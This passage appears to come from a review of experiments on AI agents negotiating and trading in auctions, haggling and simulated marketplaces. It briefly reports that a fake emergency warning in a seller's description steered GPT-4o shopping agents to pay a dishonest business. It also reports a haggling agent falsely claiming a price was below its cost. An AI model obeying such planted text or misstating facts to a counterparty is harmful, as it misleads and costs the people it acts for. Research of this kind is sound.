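| Patience of buyer and seller | Buyer's share in the benchmark | Buyer's share among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

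All nine models showed this pattern. Relative to the benchmark, the stronger side concedes too much, whether it is buying or selling. The agents did not settle too soon, since they took three rounds on average and the benchmark takes only 1.25.

Averaged over all levels of patience, buyers got 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's, including 91% with Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max. Because each model played against itself, a high buyer share could come from a tough buyer or a soft seller. To tell which, Liang and Xu paired the three companies' strongest models with one another. Qwen3-Max was a fairly ordinary buyer but a soft seller. It got about 60% of the surplus as a buyer, between GPT-5.2 (55%) and Gemini 3 Pro (67%), but kept only 27% as a seller, while the other two kept 43% and 48%.

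Some of the older models accepted deals with an expected loss, although they were instructed to reject them. At least one side did so in 36% of negotiations between GPT-4o-mini agents and 20% of those between Qwen2.5-14B agents. The three strongest models never did when they negotiated with copies of themselves. Many of these losses may be due to arithmetic mistakes rather than generosity. Buyers, who had to estimate uncertain revenue, accepted them more often than sellers, who only had to compare the payment with their costs.

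*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each, with every model both buying and selling. The opponent was a program with known rules, which avoided the problem of separating the effects of two AI negotiators. When a profitable deal was possible, twelve models took between 52% and 69% of the surplus on average. Claude Opus 4.6 took the most. A simple rule that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its limit price with each offer got 39%.

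The thirteenth model, GPT-4o-mini, took 19%. It had also done badly in the house and supply-chain negotiations, but here it did badly partly because it reached a deal in only 52% of the cases where one was possible. A model can therefore bargain badly without being too eager to agree.

The twelve newer models are not soft compared with an equal split, but they earn only 57% to 77% of what the best strategy against this particular program would earn. Concession bias does not explain all of this gap. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.7 the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude, it caught up with the best strategy, so its shortfall had come from uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from the same information.

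Each model also kept the same bargaining style against different kinds of opponents. Some opened far from their limit and held firm, some opened just as far but then conceded, and others accepted early. Newer versions were not always tougher. GPT-5.5 took more than GPT-5.4 (61% against 53%), but Claude Opus 4.7 took slightly less than Opus 4.6 (66% against 69%).

### Why do they concede?

The best-known example is Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Customers talked the agent into numerous discounts over the office chat. It gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% employee discount when almost all customers were Anthropic employees, the agent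 announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to agree to requests. That could explain the discounts, but not why the agent failed to take up an offer of 100 dollars for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost 15 dollars online. Accepting would have both pleased the customer and made a profit.

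In the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as chief executive, partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts. One of its rules barred any price with a margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop began to make money, according to The Decoder. But Anthropic had also switched to newer models, so the improvement can't be credited to the chief executive alone. By June 2026 the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

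Qian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three possible causes for the concessions in their chip game: training on cooperative conversations, caution when there is no feedback about results, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes.

Liang and Xu doubt that training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, explains the differences they found. They argue that if this training made models favour buyers, all three companies' models would do so, and they don't. This is a good argument against a shared bias towards buyers, but a weaker one against a general willingness to concede, because when a model plays against itself, equal concessions on both sides cancel out in the final split. Training could still be the common cause of the tendency towards an even split, which all nine models shared.

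Testing whether training for helpfulness makes models weak bargainers would require varying that training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, and keeping everything else the same. None of these studies did that. Oh and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, on negotiations that people had rated highly. They measured its bargaining with a score that combines the buyer's share of the surplus, the reduction from the seller's first price, and how well the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. After training, the score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 when several products were on offer but barely changed with a single product. This shows that training can change how a model bargains, but not that training for helpfulness caused the original weakness.

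Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence that the other side's language matters. They had models negotiate against a program that chose its price before a language model put the offer into words. All 13 models took a smaller share of the surplus, by 1 to 6 percentage points, when the wording gave clues to the program's attitude than when it gave few. The researchers think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure unsettled them. The loss was smaller for all 11 models they retested with real product prices.

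Instructions are another possible cause. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) put language models into a simulated stock market with roles such as value investor or speculator. The agents followed their assigned strategies even when they lost money, and Lopez-Lira concludes that they don't pursue profit unless instructed to. If so, an agent with no clear goal probably won't hold out for a better price. But these experiments varied the agents' trading strategies, not their willingness to concede in a negotiation.

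Telling an agent to make money isn't always enough either. The shopkeeping agent's prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to "generate profits", but the agent still gave away its stock.

More specific instructions have worked better. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the design explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, but the patience figures in the prompt accounted for 90% of that explained variation. Oh and colleagues asked buyers to estimate the seller's cost and calculate their own share of the surplus as they bargained. With a single product, this raised GPT-5.1's score from 1.85 to 2.03 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.46 to 1.78, so even fairly recent models had been bargaining below their ability.

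Cosentino and colleagues' exchange plans were also specific but didn't help. They set out what form an offer should take, but not what a good deal would be worth. The more successful prompts gave agents a number to bargain with, as the house buyers' prompts had done with a target of 225,000.

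## Do language models reach the competitive price in a double auction?

In double auctions with language models, prices have usually stayed further from the competitive level than they did among the people in Smith's first session. Most of the models held out for too much and left profitable trades unmade, and generosity was seldom the cause. Yet some models from the same companies had given way easily when they haggled in pairs.

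In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, Jia and Yuan (2024) gave GPT-4 agents the values and costs from Smith's first session, where the competitive price is 2.00. The agents made five or six trades in each of five rounds, at average prices between 2.02 and 2.20, but alpha fluctuated between 2.7% and 20%.

### Smith's first session with AI traders

Struski and colleagues used the same values and costs to test three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran ten markets with each model. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all copies of one model, and ran for five rounds. The competitive quantity is six trades per round.

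A round has up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software randomly picks one agent that hasn't traded yet. The agent sees its own reservation price, the best standing bid and ask, and the history of offers, and may then make an offer under the usual rules of a continuous double auction. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise profit, but no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading.

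| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini: trades | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini: efficiency | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 mini: alpha | 27.6% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4: trades | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4: efficiency | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4: alpha | 20.1% | 22.1% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 15.6% |
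| Gemini 3.1 Pro: trades | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: efficiency | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: alpha | 24.7% | 20.6% | 25.7% | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Smith's subjects: trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Smith's subjects: alpha | 11.8% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 3.5% |

GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern. Its average price fell from 2.33 to 2.13 and its alpha more than halved, but alpha in its last round was still about the same as in Smith's first round. The two larger models showed no steady improvement.

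GPT-5.4's average price in the first round was exactly 2.00, but its markets realised less than half of the possible surplus. Missing trades probably explain only part of this loss. The six competitive trades are worth 2.50, 2.00, 1.50, 1.00, 0.50 and 0, so the best three would realise 80% of the surplus. GPT-5.4 averaged three trades in the third round but realised only 56%, which suggests that agents with little to gain sometimes traded in place of those with more to gain.

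But Smith's 22 subjects are a demanding benchmark. MobLab's mostly unpaid students realised 81.5% of the surplus on average, with an alpha of 28%. GPT-5.4 mini did better on both measures from the second round on. The comparison is loose because MobLab's markets were smaller and each student could trade several units.

### One cent at a time

Agents in these markets mostly improved on the standing offer by a single cent. This puts an agent at the front of the queue at almost no cost to its profit, but bids and asks can take a long time to meet. If the best bid is 1.00 and the best ask is 3.00, the two sides need about 200 one-cent steps before anyone trades. All 22 agents share the round's 300 turns, and a turn counts even if the agent makes no offer.

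The models differed in how long their agents waited before accepting an offer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents accepted when the gap between bid and ask averaged about 50 cents. GPT-5.4's agents nearly always waited until the gap had almost closed, and many rounds ran out of turns before that happened.

The cap on turns therefore accounts for some of GPT-5.4's missing trades. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but reply that a market is less efficient until it converges. The agents also could not plan well around the cap, because the prompt mentioned it without giving its size. Requiring each new offer to improve the price by at least ten cents would reduce the 200 steps to 20, but the experiment had no such rule.

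An agent that holds out until the round ends earns nothing, so holding out does not serve its self-interest. Smith's sellers changed their offers when they saw how much money they were missing out on. The GPT-5.4 agents could also see the whole history of offers and trades, but the number of trades they made rose and fell from round to round without a clear trend.

The same agents made strangely generous opening offers. When a seller made the first offer in a market, the buyers nearly always started by bidding their full value, and when a buyer went first, the sellers started by asking only their cost. They could have started with a more ambitious offer and revised it later. Struski and colleagues describe this as an extreme case of anchoring on the first offer, but an agent that quotes its own reservation price (its value or cost) is not copying the first offer. Not all models behaved this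 way. GPT-5.4 mini partly reversed the pattern, and in some runs the side that went first opened at its reservation price.

GPT-5.4 mini's buyers conceded more than its sellers. More than 90% of the sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of the buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. Buyers accepted asks about 25 cents above the standing bid, whereas sellers mostly waited for the gap to close. Average prices were above 2.00 in every round, which fits this pattern. In the house negotiations with small OpenAI models, by contrast, the sellers conceded.

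The model with these accommodating buyers produced the most efficient markets, which suggests that some concession helps a continuous auction work. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents accepted even larger gaps, and their markets had scattered prices and lost between 17% and 42% of the surplus. An agent that accepts too early may trade with the wrong partner, as in the continuous auction where all eight traders quoted their reservation prices. Three models are too few to determine how much concession would be best.

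Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one of the three models that showed its reasoning. When its agents closed a trade, they wrote more about urgency and certainty, with words such as "waiting" and "secure", and less about strategy and improving the price. This is consistent with agents caring about profit first and about completing the trade later, although their written reasoning may not reflect what determined the decision.

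Prices above the competitive level, together with one-cent undercutting, can also look like collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that AI sellers collude more when they can talk to one another. But GPT-5.4 mini's prices were too high even in Struski's markets, where agents could communicate only through their offers, so a high price alone is weak evidence of collusion.

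Under identical rules, efficiency in Struski's markets ranged from 36% to 91% depending on the model and the round. This variation weighs against the conclusion that *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) draws from Gode and Sunder's random traders, that efficiency depends mostly on market structure. Struski's experiment had no random traders as a control. They would probably have achieved higher efficiency than GPT-5.4, because a random offer often closes much of the gap between bid and ask, and 300 turns allow many attempts.

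### The same agents under two kinds of auction

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) kept the agents, values and costs the same and changed only the trading rules. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The competitive price is between 65 and 70, and the largest possible surplus is 120. Each model played ten markets of five periods under each set of rules. The software moved any offer beyond an agent's reservation price back to that price, so nobody could trade at a loss.

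| Model | Efficiency in a call market | Efficiency in a continuous double auction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 35% |

On average, the call market realised 89% of the surplus and the continuous auction 72%. The number of trades per period was similar, at 2.55 and 2.42. Part of the difference in surplus therefore probably comes from who traded, because only the call market ranks offers before matching them.

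In the continuous auction, buyers also bid further below their values, and sellers asked further above their costs. This was risky because each agent had only one turn per period, on which it could accept an offer, post one or pass. An agent whose offer was too aggressive could not improve it afterwards. People in Smith's auction could keep revising their offers, so Chupilkin's continuous auction is a harsher test than Smith's.

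No model was best under both auction rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only one of the four to do better in the continuous auction. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-5 mini under both rules, so the smaller model's advantage in Struski's markets does not always hold.

### When everyone's values are public

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in a single-round sealed auction. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price. The software matches bids with asks as in a call market, but each pair trades at the midpoint of its own two prices. Buyers cannot bid above their value, and sellers cannot ask below their cost.

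The researchers ran 30 such markets with three levels of information. At the first level, agents knew only their own value or cost. At the second, they also knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. At the third, they knew all six values and costs. For nine of the ten models, the realised surplus was lower at the third level than at the second.

| Model | Efficiency with rankings | Efficiency with all values and costs |
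|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The agents' offers still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, each model would have realised more than 99% of the surplus. But many buyers bid less than their sellers asked. When all the numbers were public, sellers asked for more above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

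In the eight-trader market, this can happen even when everybody knows the competitive range. Suppose the buyers with values 10 and 8 both bid 6, the lowest competitive price, and the sellers with costs 3 and 5 both ask 7, the highest. No bid reaches an ask, so the market loses the entire surplus of 10. If the same traders know only their own values and costs and each insist on a gain of 1, the bids are 9 and 7, the asks are 4 and 6, and both trades happen.

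Erdogan's results fit this explanation. The competitive range lies between the seller's cost and the buyer's value in the last profitable pair, so a pair with little to gain leaves little room for disagreement. When that pair could gain between 2 and 8, exact information increased the number of trades for several models. When it could gain between 35 and 50, exact information reduced the number of trades for nine models and left it unchanged for Claude Sonnet 5.

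Pricing each trade at the midpoint of the pair's own offers also gives every trader a reason to hold out, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. Among the eight traders, the buyer with value 10 saves 0.50 by bidding 9 instead of 10. The lower bid would gain that buyer nothing in a call market with a single price, because only the last matched pair's offers affect the price.

In a theoretical study of sealed auctions, Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2015) find that strategic behavior hardly affects efficiency even in small markets, but they study traders with private information and an auction that sets one price for everyone. People may also hold out less for a better price than theory predicts. In *Price Formation in Single Call Markets*, Cason and Friedman (1997) found that traders' offers in laboratory call markets revealed more of their values and costs than they would in equilibrium,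 especially when the traders were experienced.

People in Kimbrough and Smyth's experiment still found the competitive price when they knew all the values and costs, unless individual traders had market power. But they traded in a continuous auction over several periods. If a buyer bid 6 and a seller asked 7, both could revise their offers, which Erdogan's agents could not do. The one-shot format may explain much of the difference between people and models. The agents also ran at a low reasoning setting, and more deliberation might have led them to better offers.

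When the researchers gave the exact numbers to only one side, that side received a larger share of the gains. This happened with both buyers and sellers in all four models they tested, so the agents used the information to ask for more. Exact information still lowered efficiency when different models traded with each other, by 5 to 15 percentage points in all six pairings of four different models.

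### The same information in haggling and barter

Erdogan and colleagues also had one buyer and one seller haggle over a single item. The agents took turns to make offers, for up to six messages in the longest version. They knew either that a profitable price existed or exactly what the item was worth to both sides. If they reach a deal at price *p*, its score is

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

An equal split scores 1, and no deal scores 0. A score of 0.17 corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4.

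With exact information and six messages, seven of the ten models scored higher than when they knew only that a profitable price existed. GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Grok 4.7 reached a deal every time, up from 80% of the time, but on much less equal terms, and its average fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

The order of moves mattered most when the negotiation had only two messages, which made it an ultimatum game. With exact information, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus in deals they proposed and 0.4% in deals they accepted. People often reject such one-sided offers, but these agents both made and accepted them.

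This also helps explain why exact information did so much more damage in the auction. An agent that sees an ambitious offer can still concede and save the trade, but in a sealed auction both sides make their demands at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's.

Haggling agents could also hold out for too long. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.40 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.60 in its private reasoning. It later rejected 26, which was close to the buyer's limit of 26.60. Both sides could have gained from that price, but they never made a deal.

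The clearest cases of agents accepting too little seem to be mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing deal in 13 of 180 negotiations between copies of itself without exact information, and the software blocked every attempt. In 11 of the 13 cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should reject the offer. One of these was a buyer with a value of 41.40 that tried to accept a price of 55. The model never made this mistake when it had exact information.

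In a third game, two agents bartered goods that they valued differently. Unlike a money price, the terms of a barter can change the size of the total gain. Suppose A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55, while B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If A gives three X for three Y, A gains 30 and B gains 270. If A instead gives one X for three Y, A gains 120 and B gains 80, so the total gain falls from 300 to 200.

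Some models used exact values to find deals that raised their own gain at the expense of the total. When agents learned the other side's exact values and not just which good it preferred, GPT-6 Sol's share of the maximum gain fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, and its agents made more counteroffers of this kind. Other models needed the exact values to find a good trade. Claude Sonnet 5's share, for example, rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten goods, where the best exchange is much harder to find, nine of the ten models did better with exact values.

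### Agents told to maximise their own gain

Struski and Erdogan both prompted agents to pursue their own profit. Erdogan's bargaining prompt also ruled out any extra reward for agreement, equality, fairness or the other agent's payoff. Trade in their auctions failed because agents held out, so we can't learn from these results what happens when every agent concedes. The results suggest, however, that a model's habit of conceding in conversation need not carry over to an auction where it only submits a price.

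Another experiment by Erdogan and colleagues comes closer to testing a different motive. They asked a third copy of the model to propose a barter that would maximise the two traders' total gain, which both traders could accept or reject. This mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum. When the traders negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better with rankings than with exact values. Precise information was more useful to the mediator, which was not trying to keep the gains for itself, although it also had a different prompt and way of communicating.

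None of the double auctions above included agents instructed to be generous. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gave trading agents unselfish objectives, including an "efficiency-loving" one, but it used a market where sellers can overcharge customers or provide the wrong treatment, rather than a double auction.

### A comparison with random bidders

Erdogan's auction experiment, like Struski's, had no random traders as a control. Much of the high efficiency of Gode and Sunder's random traders came from repeated attempts, which a one-shot auction does not allow. A simulated electricity market that includes random bidders gives some idea of how they perform with a single attempt.

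*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) studies a market in which ten households with solar panels sell electricity to ten without them. Households that fail to trade with each other buy from the utility at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour or sell to it at 10. Every buyer's limit is therefore 20 cents, and every seller's is 10. In each of 100 rounds, the households submit sealed offers, and all trades happen at the same price.

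The random bidders choose any price from 10 to 20. If each household trades one unit, the number of trades equals the number of bids among the ten highest of the 20 offers. Bids and asks have the same distribution, so on average five of the ten possible trades happen. With only one attempt per round, random bidders realise about half of this market's surplus, far less than Gode and Sunder's did.

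GPT-5 mini's agents traded more than the random bidders throughout, so the trading rules alone clearly don't explain how much they traded. They also started well enough that a simple learning program, which usually repeats its most profitable price so far and occasionally tries another, needed about 40 rounds to catch up.

But the price among GPT-5 mini agents rose from about 14 to 18 and was still rising when the simulation ended. This reduced the buyers' share of the surplus from about 60% to 20%. The buyers conceded to the sellers even though they were told to maximise their own surplus over future rounds. Efficiency did not fall, because every price from 10 to 20 is competitive when there are equal numbers of identical buyers and identical sellers.

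Lotfi and colleagues explain that a buyer who refuses 18 has to pay the utility 20, and that sellers learn from each successful round that they can ask for more. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a seller who refuses 12 gets only 10 from the utility, so buyers could have pushed the price down in the same way. Prices also rose among the simple learning programs, which have no training in helpfulness, but settled at about 16.5.

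## What happens when agents haggle in pairs or choose among posted offers?

In a double auction, all traders can see the best bid and the best ask, so buyers don't need to search for a cheaper seller. Most shopping has no such central list. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, agents already have protocols for reaching a service, paying for it and checking who is behind it, but none for deciding who gets something that several agents want. Without an auction, competitive prices depend on buyers who compare offers and reject bad ones.

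### Why a small search cost matters so much

*A Model of Price Adjustment* (Diamond, 1971) shows how badly this can go wrong. In the model, each store sets a price every period and each shopper visits one store. Shoppers learn the price only once they are inside, then either buy or try another store in the next period.

A shopper who expects to find the same price elsewhere will pay slightly more than that price today, because another trip takes time or effort. Stores know this and charge a little more. New shoppers then expect higher prices and tolerate them, so stores can raise prices again. Diamond proved that even though the stores never coordinate, after a finite number of periods they charge the monopoly price, which is the price that would maximise their joint profit.

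Suppose every buyer values one unit at 10, and every seller can supply any number of units at a cost of 4 each. The competitive price is 4. The first price quote is free, but each further quote costs a buyer 0.10.

If all sellers charge 4, one of them can raise its price to 4.09 without losing a customer. A buyer who has already arrived could save 0.09 by going elsewhere, but the trip would cost 0.10. The other sellers can do the same, and once they all charge 4.09, each can raise its price to 4.18. This continues until the price reaches 10. A seller who then cuts its price to 9 attracts no new buyers, because they learn of the cut only after they arrive.

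The result is the same if another quote costs a cent or if there are a thousand sellers. In Diamond's model, new stores split the customers among more sellers, which lowers each seller's profit but not the price.

In this example, the high price only moves money from buyers to sellers, since every buyer still buys one unit. In Diamond's model, shoppers buy less when the price is higher, so a high price also reduces the quantity sold and the total surplus.

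Diamond admitted that he chose his assumptions more for mathematical convenience than for realism. One assumption was that a store's prices don't affect how many shoppers visit it later. He expected that if cheap stores gained customers over time, the price would settle between the competitive and the monopoly level.

### Buyers who take the first offer

Diamond's problem can persist even though an AI agent can check another website with almost no effort. An agent that accepts the first offer within its limit behaves as if another quote weren't worth getting. If sellers know that the limit is 10, they can charge 10 immediately.

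Sellers can profit from this habit even without knowing each buyer's limit. In the eight-trader market, the buyers have limits of 10, 8, 6 and 4. Suppose one of them, chosen at random, visits the seller whose cost is 3. At a price of 6, three of the four buyers would accept, so the seller earns 2.25 on average. At a price of 8, only two would accept, but the average profit rises to 2.50. The seller therefore charges 8, although the competitive price is between 6 and 7.

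Buyers who compare prices can bring them down for the others. Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Consumer Search*, describe a model by the economist Stahl in which some buyers see every price and the rest pay to search. Sellers choose their prices at random from a range. If they all charged the same price above cost, one could undercut the rest slightly and win all the buyers who compare. If they all charged exactly their cost, one could raise its price and still sell to buyers who don't look further.

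The same reasoning works for first-offer agents with a limit of 10 and sellers with a cost of 4. Let *m* be the share of buyers who compare all prices, *N* the number of sellers, and *F(p)* the probability that a seller charges *p* or less. Every price that sellers use must earn them the same expected profit:

(p − 4) × [m(1 − F(p))^(N−1) + (1 − m)/N] = 6(1 − m)/N

The left side is the profit per unit multiplied by the seller's expected share of all buyers. The seller always gets an equal share of the first-offer agents, but it must charge less than all its rivals to win the buyers who compare. The right side is the profit from charging 10 and selling only to first-offer agents. Together, the sellers earn 6(1 − *m*) per buyer, so the average price paid is 10 − 6*m*.

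| Share of buyers who compare | Number of sellers | Average price paid | Paid by first-offer agents | Paid by buyers who compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 10 | 10 | – |
| Half | 2 | 7 | 7.30 | 6.70 |
| Half | 10 | 7 | 8.67 | 5.33 |
| All | 2 or more | 4 | – | 4 |

When half of the buyers compare offers, the agents that take the first offer pay less than 10 even though they don't compare. But they pay more when there are more sellers. With ten sellers, each one is unlikely to be the cheapest, so it more often sets a high price and relies on buyers who don't compare.

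### People and posted prices

Experiments with people also show that prices depend on the trading rules. *An Experimental Examination of Two Exchange Institutions* (Plott and Smith, 1978) is one of a series of laboratory studies that varied how traders communicate prices and make contracts. *A Comparison of Posted-Offer and Double-Auction Pricing Institutions* (Ketcham, Smith and Williams, 1984) used a computerised market in which sellers posted prices, with some of the basic features of American retail. Prices tended to be higher and efficiency lower than in a double auction.

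The size of this effect depended on other parts of the design, such as the supply and demand the experimenters chose. Posting prices doesn't always help the side that does it. In Smith's early market where only sellers could call out prices, the price fell below the competitive level.

Diamond's mechanism probably explains little of this evidence, because buyers in the usual laboratory market with posted prices can choose among all the sellers at no cost. Sellers may instead benefit because buyers cannot make counteroffers. When people haggle in pairs, the typical failure can be different. In Chamberlin's classroom markets, students traded too much, at prices that were mostly too low.

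### A simulated market for meals and repairs

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some AI agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, messages them, receives order proposals and pays for one.

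A purchase is worth something to the customer only if it meets all their requirements, in which case it is worth twice the average price of the items. If meals average 11 dollars, the right meal is worth 22, so buying it for 10 dollars brings a gain of 12. If the customer requires live music and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the 10 dollars. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

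With ordinary keyword search, the leading models did better than a rule that considered only dishes and price, buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the software narrowed the choice to the three best matches, GPT-4.1 found deals that brought welfare close to the highest possible level.

AI buyers shopped worse when they saw longer lists of search results. When the number of results rose from three to 100 in the restaurant market, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its customers also did worse.

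Agents' tendency to accept the first offer may explain why more contacts didn't help. In a separate test by Bansal and colleagues, models given three proposals chose the first in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement puts the rate of choosing the first at 100% for GPT-4o, 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent that contacts 100 businesses but accepts the first reply has compared very little, and a longer list makes that reply more likely to come from an unsuitable business.

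The acceptance rates don't show how much money agents lose by taking the first proposal. In a similar test of whether agents prefer businesses at the top of a list, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were identical too, the agents lost nothing. The samples also seem small, since the percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth.

Newer models have replaced all of these, but researchers still check whether the order of the options affects a model's choice. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, does this first, because a model's choices can't reveal its preferences if they depend on the order.

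Sellers could also easily persuade some agents not to compare offers, which in effect raised those agents' search costs. One business description contained a fake emergency warning that competitors were closed or under investigation and that agents must not contact them. Instructions like this redirected all payments from GPT-4o agents to the dishonest business, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by every manipulation in the experiment.

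Sellers can make the same mistake as buyers. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an AI seller received opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50 from three buyers. It negotiated only with the buyer who had bid $10.50 and got 1.5% of the available surplus. That buyer's limit was $25.40, while another buyer could have paid up to $40.11.

After reinforcement learning, the seller asked all three buyers for 34.99 and waited. One raised its bid from 10.45 to 18.00, which suggested a larger budget, and eventually paid 32.50, giving the seller 84.7% of the surplus. These are single negotiations, not averages, but they show that holding out can also help a seller find the right trading partner.

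### What if sellers notice?

The businesses in Microsoft's simulation did not learn from earlier sales. Their menu prices were drawn at random, so the measured losses don't include the effect Diamond described, in which sellers raise prices because buyers don't shop around. If most buyers accepted the first proposal, businesses would have good reason to answer faster and charge more.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) makes a similar distinction in theory. It compares an AI assistant that shows a consumer the two best products with an agent that chooses the best one. Delegating the choice removes the consumer's mistakes in comparing products, but the effect on welfare still depends on how firms change their prices. A test with fixed prices can therefore show whether an agent shops well, but not how prices change when everyone uses it.

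### When buyers can't judge what they need

Comparing prices also helps less when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with medical treatment or car repairs. Economists call these credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Alexander Erlei and Lukas Meub tested such a market with GPT-5.1 agents, varying the trading rules and the sellers' motives.

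Each market has four buyers and four sellers, called experts. A buyer's problem is equally likely to be small or big. A small treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while a big treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer. Buyers see every expert's prices for both treatments and either choose an expert or stay out and receive 1.60.

The experts worked under one of three sets of rules:

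- In the free market, they could provide either treatment and charge for either.
- Under verifiability, they had to charge for the treatment they provided.
- Under liability, they had to solve the buyer's problem, but could still charge for the big treatment after providing the small one.

The experts' prompts gave them no objective, or told them to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer (inequity-averse), or to maximise the two sides' total payoff (efficiency-loving). In markets that lasted a single round, the combination of rules and motives determined whether buyers took part at all:

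| Rules | No objective | Self-interested | Inequity-averse | Efficiency-loving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | None | None | None | Nearly all |
| Verifiability | All | None | None | All |
| Liability | All | All | All | All |

Under liability, every buyer entered the market whatever the experts' motives, but prices weren't competitive. In theory, competition among self-interested experts should bring the price of the big treatment down to 5, but they charged 8 on average, as did experts with no objective. A monopolist would also charge 8, because buyers would rather stay out than pay 9. Erlei's earlier *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) found similar prices under liability. Buyers could compare all four prices for free, but these markets ran for only one round, so the experts couldn't learn from losing customers to a cheaper rival.

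Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets without the liability rule. Prices fell within a few rounds and most buyers took part. The table compares the markets in which buyers could not recognise an expert from an earlier round with results for human subjects in an experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011). Undertreatment means giving the small treatment for a big problem. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain that traders achieved, where gain is measured against what they would get by staying out.

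| Experts | Undertreatment: free market | Undertreatment: verifiability | Price paid: free market | Price paid: verifiability | Efficiency: free market | Efficiency: verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 53% | 5.35 | 5.19 | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 100% | 4.66 | 2.70 | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, self-interested | 100% | 97% | 3.95 | 2.67 | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, inequity-averse | 2% | 0% | 4.37 | 5.80 | 89% | 75% |
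| GPT-5.1, efficiency-loving | 6% | 3% | 3.43 | 4.27 | 87% | 95% |

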